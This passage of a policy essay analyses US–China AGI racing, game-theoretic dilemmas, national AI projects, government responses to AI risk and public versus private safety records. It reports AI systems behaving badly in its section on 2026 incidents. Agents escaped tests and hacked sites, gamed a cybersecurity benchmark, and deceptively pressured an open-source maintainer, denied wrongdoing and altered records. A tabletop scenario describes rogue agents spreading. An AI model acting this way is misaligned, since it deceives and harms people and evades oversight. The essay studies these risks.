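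On the fourth assumption, they argued in 2025 that no AGI race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers were still moving between countries, and the weights of many frontier models were openly available. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had found no good public evidence that China was racing to AGI. American officials now often talk about keeping their lead, so part of this account may be out of date. But neither country is publicly known to have a single national project, and an American one could lead China to start its own.

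### Two kinds of dilemma

Supporters of racing may agree that it would be better if nobody raced and still think that their own country has to. They would be right if the race were a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table shows this view using Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers. The first number in each cell is for the United States and the second is for China.

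| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing gets the United States 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does too. With their numbers, the payoffs are:

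| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the United States gets 10 if both countries hold back and only 2 if it races alone. If it expects China to race, it should still race, since racing gets it 1 and holding back gets it 0. Both countries could therefore end up racing because each suspects the other will, even though neither wanted to. Inspections could solve this problem without the threat of punishment, because a country that knows its rival is holding back has no reason to cheat.

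The trust needed to hold back depends on the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back gives the United States an average of 10*p*, and racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even quite poor inspections might be enough. But if racing alone were worth 9.9 instead of 2, the situation would still be a trust dilemma, and the United States would need to be about 91 percent sure that China would hold back.

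Another example in the same paper is closer to that less hopeful case. The United States is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control, and sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States stops, so it goes ahead. Inspections would change its decision only if they convinced it that the second chance was below 10 percent.

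Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a trust dilemma, but in three steps. They first lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, which leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because of the benefits of cooperation. This last change makes each side clearly prefer to hold back if the other does. They warn that the order of the payoffs matters more than the exact numbers.

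Much of the disagreement depends on how dangerous it would be to race alone. If a country without close rivals could take the time to build a safe superintelligence, racing alone might be very attractive, and the prisoner's dilemma would be the better description. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a country that built one would probably lose control of it even without rivals. Some people want a national project because they expect it to use its lead for safety, but the more confident they are that it would succeed, the more reason each country has to seek that lead.

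### Bargaining between two governments

A race between two governments might still be easier to stop than one between many companies, as Seth Herd's comparison with nuclear non-proliferation suggests. If five American and four Chinese companies tried to agree on a pause, 36 pairs of companies might distrust each other, compared with one pair if the two governments negotiated instead. Governments can also check compliance with satellites and spies, punish companies at home, and offer each other concessions on trade or Taiwan that no company could make.

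The Cold War is good evidence that hostile governments can cooperate on a dangerous technology. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most other countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their nuclear material. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. But the treaty did not stop the two superpowers from racing each other, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986. A similar agreement on AI might keep AGI away from smaller countries and terrorists while the United States and China rushed to build it. That would reduce misuse but do little about loss of control.

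To slow their own race, the two governments would need to inspect each other. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal military secrets. The problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and both sides use it widely. Katzke and Futerman think this rules out a treaty on AI in general but not one on superintelligence, because building it would require unusually large data centers and the rest of the economy would not yet depend on it.

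This is plausible for a secret government project in the desert, but less convincing for companies like OpenAI, whose next product may also be their attempt at superintelligence. Inspectors would have to distinguish a training run for a better coding assistant from one for something much more dangerous. A merger could make inspection easier if the merged project did all frontier training at a few known sites. Training methods that spread the work over many small data centers would make inspection harder.

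Katzke and Futerman think leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence would rarely need the threat of punishment. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect enforcement would have to be very strong, perhaps with penalties for small violations. Their caution seems wise, because leaders may not agree on how dangerous superintelligence is, and some might accept a large risk for a chance to dominate the world.

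### The 2026 talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI repeatedly. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure whether the new dialogue channels from the May meeting would prove useful. The two governments announced their AI dialogue in September and described its purpose in almost the same words, to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

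Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called in Shenzhen for more coordination on safety and said AI must always remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology at the same summit.

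The most concrete result was about weapons. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting did not mention this agreement. The agreement concerns how armies use AI, so a country could keep it while training a superintelligence as fast as possible.

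These talks give modest support to the idea that two governments can bargain. The United States and China set up channels within a few months despite serious disputes, and sharing test methods could help each side judge how dangerous its own models are. But nothing they have announced limits what either country can train. Bessent also called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. An official who believes this may well value being ahead more than mutual restraint, which would make the situation closer to a prisoner's dilemma, at least as American leaders see it.

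The United States also kept trying to increase its lead. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new limits would test a fragile détente. Earlier in the year, Chinese commentators argued that more restrictions would only push China to become self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026). In the race model, such restrictions could lower the safety ceiling even if they increased the American lead. If the lead rose from 0.3 to 0.36 but China's enmity rose from 0.75 to 1, the ceiling would fall from 0.4 to 0.36.

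### China's computing power and its control over companies

A large gap in computing power would make it harder for China to respond to an American merger. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips, according to AsiaOne. He also said Chinese firms had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own.

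But a large lead in computing power can bring only a small lead in time. The best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that this may be because catching up usually takes less computing power than moving the frontier forward, especially if a developer can learn from its competitors' models. An American project might therefore have far more chips than China and still have only a few months to spare for safety tests. If China could not keep up by building data centers, it would also have more reason to use theft or sabotage.

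China would probably find it easier than the United States to make its companies obey an agreement. Since 2023 it has required developers to pass a security assessment and register many AI services before offering them to the public. In 2020 regulators halted the stock market launch of Ant Group, one of the country's most valuable companies, two days before trading was due to begin. Both examples suggest that Beijing could order a pause in AI training, though neither involved one. Washington would have difficulty checking that the order was real, because Chinese courts and newspapers would be unlikely to expose a secret project that the leadership had approved.

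The American government has the opposite problem. Reporters and whistleblowers would probably reveal a large violation, but a president who promised Xi a six-month pause might not have clear authority to impose it on every developer. He might have to rely on export controls or the Defense Production Act, neither of which Congress wrote for this purpose, while the companies challenged him in court. More government control could therefore help the United States make a promise China would believe. Congress could provide that control without merging the companies, by giving a regulator the power to stop training runs. This would probably alarm China less than a national project to reach superintelligence first.

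## When would governments take loss of control seriously?

If governments recognize AI's power before its danger, as Seth Herd expects, they will at first try to get AGI sooner. A government would slow down only if its leaders also believed that their own AI could escape control, and they have little experience with weapons that can act against their operators' intentions.

A calculation shows why the two beliefs have opposite effects. Suppose a pause would reduce the chance of losing control by *a* and increase the chance that a rival wins the race by *b*. Let *r* measure how bad a rival's victory would be, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as losing control). A pause is worthwhile if *a* is greater than *r* × *b*. If a pause would make loss of control 3 percentage points less likely and a Chinese victory 10 points more likely, a president should pause only if a Chinese victory would be less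 than 30 percent as bad as losing control.

A president who learns that AI is more powerful than expected may conclude that losing to China would be worse, which raises *r* and makes a pause less attractive. To choose a pause, the president would probably have to believe that *a* is large or that *b* is small. A government is more likely to get there if:

1. Officials expect AGI soon.
2. They have seen incidents or demonstrations in which AI escaped control.
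3. The state has its own experts.
4. The danger threatens the state itself.
5. A pause would not hand victory to a rival.
6. Voters care.

### Expecting AGI soon

Leaders give little attention to dangers that seem decades away. In March 2025, a RAND researcher told American lawmakers to plan for an AGI that could "break out of the box" and act beyond human control (The Washington Times, 2025). That spring, the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and CIGI, a think tank, held a day of scenario exercises on AI. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommended that governments act immediately, partly because the most difficult scenarios might not be far off.

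By 2026 American leaders took AI very seriously, but mostly as a source of power. Trump told TIME that some people considered it bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that the investment figures seemed to support them. Herd thinks national security officials will understand AGI earlier than politicians do, because their job is to watch for changes in the balance of power. The American military is therefore a good place to look for concern about losing control of AI.

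In its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, told senior officers that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using AI with "imperfect alignment". The department wants commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. It listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. It also demanded contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a model, which became central to the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic.

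The strategy is mainly about using models that companies have already trained, and it does not define alignment. An army might reasonably accept an assistant that sometimes misunderstands orders, since officers can correct its mistakes, and still be much more careful about superintelligence. The memorandum also came out six months before the incidents of July 2026. But one of its projects is to develop AI agents for planning campaigns and choosing how to attack targets, and its unclassified text never mentions that an AI system could escape its operators.

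Aschenbrenner expects a national AGI project to work closely with this department. If the project adopted the department's current attitude, officials would judge its director by speed. The department also wants small teams to compete for future funding, based mainly on how much people use each system and how much it helps their missions. Competition like this within the project would bring back some of the rivalry that a single project is supposed to remove.

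### Incidents and demonstrations

Disasters can persuade politicians to pass laws that they have put off for years. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans. The next year, Congress passed a drug safety bill that had been stalled since 1933, requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress had also argued about oil spills for well over a decade before it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska.

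The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls these "focusing events". They are sudden and fairly rare, and the public and officials learn of them at about the same time. His comparison of American disasters suggests that attention alone often achieves little. Earthquakes tended to lead to more lasting policy work than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers were organized and had proposals ready.

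Laws passed after a disaster usually address the harm that people have just seen. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress required new oil tankers to have double hulls, but it did not try to make the country use less oil. If an AI system broke into a hospital's computers, legislators might tighten the rules for test environments or make developers pay for the damage. They would need a further argument to justify a pause in training, because the pause would be meant to prevent a much larger disaster that had not happened.

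Loss of control is also unusual because the event that convinced everyone might be irreversible. Officials would have to be convinced by smaller incidents, which could just as easily make them complacent if nobody was badly hurt. AI agents had already broken into several organizations by September 2026, when Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that significant safety legislation was unlikely before major incidents occurred.

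### Experts inside the state

Officials who cannot examine an AI system must rely on what others tell them. Its developer wants to sell it, and officials may dismiss the developer's critics as alarmists or competitors. They would find it harder to ignore a government scientist who has watched a model deceive its operators.

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that the American government has underinvested in this kind of expertise. A national commission called for $32 billion of public spending on non-military AI research by fiscal year 2026, but the government spent about a tenth of that. The main civilian cybersecurity agency also lost about 1,000 employees, a third of its staff, to budget cuts, although it has since planned to hire more than 300 people. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the president use the Defense Production Act to survey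 developers every quarter about their most capable models, including those they use only internally. Without such a survey, officials may not know what the most advanced models can do.

European governments have a similar problem. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet whose government had funded and publicly backed an AI model called FlowGPT. In the scenario, criminals then used the model for large cyberattacks. The officials could not reliably assess the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account, which might be biased. They also spent time debating whether the attacks were serious enough to count as a national crisis.

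The developer's ties to the state made action harder. To restrain the developer, the government had to admit that it had failed and accept the political and economic damage of acting against a national asset. The scenario was about misuse, but the same problem could arise if a state-backed model escaped control. The problem would be worse in a project that the government ran itself, because ministers would have to admit that their own laboratory was dangerous. Experts in a separate agency would be freer to report bad news than people whose careers depended on the project.

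### Danger to the state

Governments tend to respond more strongly to threats against themselves than to threats against companies. A company that suffers a break-in can sue, but an attack on military or government networks is a matter of national security. So an AI that might overpower a state's army should worry even leaders who care little about the public, if they believe it could happen.

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested how American policymakers might react to such a threat. They ran the same two-hour exercise four times in 2025, with a total of 50 participants playing the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen participants were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organizations.

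In the first half, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, power systems and water supplies, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents had acted on their own. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare to stop further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading. They thought doing both at once would be very difficult. In a real crisis, a government that was slow to identify a rogue AI as the cause might therefore move toward war with the country whose help it needed most.

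These results give some support to the idea that governments would change policy once officials were sure that control had been lost. In every exercise, participants said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital, and that a private line of communication with Beijing should exist beforehand. But many also thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far, so a government that waited for this much proof could act too late.

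In each exercise, at least some participants responded to the crisis by arguing that the country would need AI to defend itself against attacks by AI, and they wanted plans for developing it rapidly. A government could thus take a rogue AI very seriously and still conclude that it should build a stronger one. The exercises also skipped the hardest part of persuading officials, because the organizers told participants that AI was responsible. Real officials would have to judge incomplete evidence while companies and foreign governments argued over it.

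Smith and his coauthors expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly in response to crises rather than in advance. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether the early crises are serious enough to change minds but still survivable.

### Rivals and voters

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed, but Trump rejected the idea the next day. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he accepted that some regulation was necessary but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" describing "things that won't happen". He wanted to stay ahead of China because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins".

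In terms of the earlier calculation, Trump thinks *a* is close to zero and *r* is high, which would explain why he opposes a pause. He also said that winning would help to deal with the risks. That could be true if China's developers were much more careless than America's, because a pause that let China take the lead might then make loss of control more likely. But American developers could win the race and still lose control of superintelligence if they do not know how to control it.

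Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, took a similar position but put more emphasis on safety. He wanted guardrails so that AI "doesn't run away", but only if the United States kept its lead. An agreement with China that included inspections would make it easier for politicians like Johnson to support a slowdown, because slowing down would be less likely to help China win.

Another approach is to treat safety as part of the competition. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that AI's value to a country depends on how much benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. On this view, a country that avoids damaging accidents can beat one that only builds models faster. This could persuade leaders who care mainly about winning to spend more on safety. It is less likely to persuade them to stop, since they could still hope to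 manage accidents as they arise.

If a president expects to lose an election for ignoring AI, slowing its development becomes less politically risky, whatever the president believes about the danger. AI was a major issue in the 2026 midterm campaign, but much of the anger was about data centers, which use farmland, water and electricity. Stan mentions polling in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building them. Former President Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on AI and suggested talking about safety, children and jobs.

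Frazier and Rozenshtein write that opposition has slowed or stopped many infrastructure projects. This might delay AGI by making computing power scarcer, even if the opponents never think about loss of control. However, companies short of computing power might cut safety research before they cut training. A politician could also satisfy many of the opponents by moving a data center or lowering electricity bills, without changing how anyone develops AI.

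### The incidents of 2026

The year's incidents gave officials much clearer evidence than before. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get a better result on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI disclosed that breach in July, and the same month Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations.

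On 4 August, OpenAI reported two more escapes, including one in which a model broke into a real website. The same day, the British government's AI Security Institute published a more alarming case, in which an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). The agent researched the project's maintainers and created fake accounts to pressure one of them. When somebody pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and altered the record of its changes to make it look harmless. The institute said it had never before seen the dangers of autonomous, deceptive AI appear so clearly outside a laboratory.

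In September, OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website and tried to break into American ones. They also posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Mills says that by the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

That total sounds worse than it is. It includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some of the tests were designed to provoke bad behavior. Most of the cases caused no known real harm. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5 percent of one set of test runs, but the company had made the task impossible to complete without escaping. Some people at OpenAI consider the attack on Hugging Face a one-off that resulted from unusual tests of an unreleased model.

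The incidents were not loss of control in the full sense, because people could still stop the agents. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were also pursuing a goal that people had given them, a good test result, though by means that nobody had approved. An official could reasonably call this a security failure, but a more serious loss of control could begin the same way. Some executives and safety researchers told Mills that they had limited confidence in companies' ability to prevent all such behavior. A capable model may find a way around its restrictions that its developers never thought of.

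### How governments responded

Congress's first step came on 3 August, when the House cybersecurity committee asked Altman for a briefing (Reuters, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach*, 2026). A week later, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic. They asked OpenAI whether the models had evaded its safety controls, and cited a report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests (Rozen, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026).

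A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports that they also looked for ways to protect government computer systems.

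Trump made his toughest statement when TIME asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal websites. He said the companies "could have penalties that are not going to be acceptable to them". But he added that he did not have to destroy the industry, and repeated that regulation could put companies out of business. The next day, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to the failures. While the companies' leaders were promising to police themselves, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks.

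The European Commission went further when its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, having decided that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that fines could reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. The companies may have a defense, because the EU's AI Act exempts research and both incidents under examination happened during tests.

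Officials show more clearly that they believe in a danger when they give something up to reduce it, though a government that responds without giving anything up may also be sincere. The table compares the main responses, and includes the Trump administration's move toward testing models, which came in the spring, before the incidents.

| Response | Main concern | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
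| American move toward testing models | Misuse in cyberattacks and biological weapons | Some staff and money |
| Congressional letters and hearing | Loss of control, and damage to other organizations | Time |
| Trump's refusal to slow down | Foreign rivals | None in the race with China, but some risk with worried voters |
| Trump's threat of penalties | Loss of control that affects federal systems | None unless he carries it out |
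| White House Accord | Loss of control, with companies in charge of preventing it | Very little |
| European requests and planned investigations | Loss of control during testing | Staff, legal risk and possible conflict with Washington |

The American government paid more attention to loss of control after July, but it gave up very little to prevent it. The incidents may have been too small to change its policy, or Trump's fear of China may have outweighed them. The European Commission, whose investigations would mostly burden American companies, was readier to act on the same incidents, which partly fits the second explanation. But the Commission also had a law in force and an office to enforce it, so fear of China may not fully explain the difference.

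A larger incident would help show which of these explanations is right. If American AI agents did serious damage to federal networks and the president still refused a short pause, the rivalry with China would probably be the main obstacle. If China then agreed to inspections and the president accepted a pause, that would be even stronger evidence that the rivalry had been the main obstacle.

### A bill that mentions nationalization

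Birkland's work suggests that a disaster is more likely to change the law if somebody has already drafted a remedy. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced one in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, ten months before the July disclosures. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a testing program in the Department of Energy, which already oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

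The program would cover any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those that refused could not release their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Government testers would estimate the likelihood of loss of control and of "scheming", which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate an AI system. They would also help Congress judge whether AI might come to threaten humanity's existence.

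If superintelligence "seems likely to arise", the bill would require the Energy Department to propose ways of preventing or managing its development, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". This requirement would not give the government any power to take over a company. The bill also does not specify whether the government would nationalize a developer to stop its work or to continue it under state control.

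The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. Its definition includes AI that can match people at most mental tasks, work by itself for long periods and potentially modify itself to escape control, even if it is not far more capable than the best human experts. Officials might therefore have to consider nationalization when developers are close to AGI, while there is still some time to act.

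The bill would require developers to take part in government testing, but it would not make a good result a condition of release. A developer that cooperated could therefore release a model even if testers found that it deceived its operators. But the tests would give the state its own experts and evidence, which Congress could use to set stricter rules later. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026, according to the U.S. Senate text in a public archive of AI laws.

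*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, made the case for the bill by emphasizing national security, civil liberties and jobs, and did not rely on fear of superintelligence. Politicians worried about loss of control may need to appeal to such familiar concerns to win votes, although loss of control could then get little attention in a law that serves several purposes.

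### The Los Alamos calculation

The Manhattan Project, the usual model for a national AI project, investigated whether its work could destroy the world. In the summer of 1942, at a meeting led by J. Robert Oppenheimer in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The explosion could make the air so hot that nitrogen nuclei fused and released more energy. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the planet.

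Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, soon found strong reasons to think this could not happen. Scientists at Los Alamos kept studying the problem, and the project tested the first bomb in July 1945. In a report finished in 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller concluded that hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, whatever the temperature. They still recommended more work, because their argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

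The project investigated this danger in secret during a war, while its scientists feared that Germany might build a bomb first. Voters knew nothing about it, and nobody had seen such an accident. But the project's own experts raised the problem and knew enough physics to work on it. This is good evidence that expertise inside a state project can matter even when most of the other conditions are missing.

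The Manhattan Project's study of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere is weaker evidence that the project would have stopped. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, recalled years later that he would have abandoned the bomb if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. He never had to act on that threshold, since a few physicists could do the calculations without delaying the work, and the results were reassuring. The director of an AGI project would have no comparable calculation for the risk of losing control. Experiments might reduce the uncertainty, but they could take months, and the director would have to decide whether to stop training in the meantime.

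## Have governments run dangerous technology more safely than companies?

Governments and companies have both run power plants, reactors and weapons factories for decades, and governments have not generally been more careful. Much of the case for government control of AGI depends on state laboratories being more careful because they have no investors to satisfy and no market to lose. The Los Alamos scientists, for example, investigated a danger that no customer or competitor had asked them about. Nobody can yet test whether such care would be normal in a state AGI laboratory.

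### Public and private polluters

American environmental law sets the same limits for a city's power plant as for a company's, which allows a fair comparison. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the utilities. They used regressions to separate the effect of ownership from other influences, such as a facility's size, past violations, local poverty, and differences between states and years.

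| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any clean air violation in a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority clean air violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for a clean air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
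| Fine for a clean air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over drinking water | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The differences in compliance are small in absolute terms. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke a clean air rule in a given year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. The biggest gap was in monitoring violations, which usually mean staff took too few water samples or reported a problem late. Konisky and Teodoro think these violations are better evidence of how well a utility is managed than health violations are, since a utility may break a health limit partly because its river is dirty. An AGI project with the same weakness would be slow to test its models and to report bad results.

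Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap by arguing that public utilities have more trouble paying for compliance and face weaker penalties for violations. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise rates. If a regulator fines a public utility, the public pays. The regulator also cannot credibly threaten to close an essential public service, and public bodies have allies in the legislature. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, Congress gave it an exemption. Konisky and Teodoro quote a 1977 essay that concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

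The study cannot prove that ownership caused the difference. Public hospitals and utilities may have harder jobs in ways the data do not capture. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, the gap in compliance was no longer statistically significant. Konisky cautioned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal. A national AGI project would probably have much more money than a town's water department, but it would also be much harder to shut down, especially if the president thought the country's survival depended on it.

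A gap of this size would not by itself defeat the case for a single project. In Gan's model, which uses illustrative numbers, ending the rivalry completely cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. If a state project were 30 percent more dangerous than the model implies, its risk would still be only about 8 percent. If ending the race helps as much as these numbers suggest, a state project would have to be far worse than a typical public utility to cancel the benefit.

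### Nuclear reactors in a competitive market

In the late 1990s many American states began to let electricity producers compete. Regulators had set utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the companies that bought the utilities' power plants earned the market price. Davis and Wolfram report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that almost half of the country's 103 reactors changed hands this way. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

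Hausman (2014) tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes industry-wide trends. Hausman looked at fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure, and "initiating events", unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. All of them fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The sold reactors also produced about 10 percent more electricity, and running for more hours might have been expected to cause more accidents.

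Hausman suggests that the new owners became more careful because a safety problem could force them to shut down a very profitable reactor for months. She calls the estimates noisy because unsafe events are rare. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they saw as problems with its data and methods. They found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). If Lei and Tsai are right, the sales may not have made reactors safer, but even then they did not visibly make them less safe.

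Hausman mainly tested what happens when a private operator comes under more commercial pressure, so her study tells us less about state ownership than it may seem to. Investor-owned utilities supplied more than three-quarters of American electricity before the reforms, according to *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring* (Borenstein and Bushnell, 2015), so most of the reactors probably passed from one private owner to another. Her results are more relevant to the claim that competition lowers safety, and they count against a simple version of that claim.

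Reactor owners, though, make money by keeping a machine running, and one owner's success does not take the market away from the rest. An AI developer may gain most by releasing a better model first, so it has much more to lose from delay. The sales also left a few large companies owning more of the reactors. By the time of Davis and Wolfram's study, three companies controlled more than a third of nuclear capacity, and experience with many reactors may explain some of the improvement.

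Hausman's caveats matter even more for AI. Nobody can use small incidents to directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and limited liability gives a company too little reason to prevent one. Her explanation also depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. She warns that owners who expect to close a reactor soon might skip repairs, because they would have no future profits to protect. An AI company about to lose the race might have a similar reason to skip tests.

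### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

In 1946 the US Congress gave a federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a near monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build power reactors. The AEC then had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that one agency could not do all three properly, and that the AEC put weapons and promotion ahead of safety.

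The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was in a hurry even though no American company could compete with it. In 1953 one commissioner, Thomas Murray, described a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union and warned that countries short of energy would side with whoever won. Two years later another commissioner, Willard Libby, said the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power before it got started. According to Walker and Wellock, other AEC officials shared this view. They knew a serious accident could ruin the industry, but also worried that strict rules would drive away investors.

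In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts had reservations about its safety, but the commission approved construction anyway. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, but little radiation escaped.

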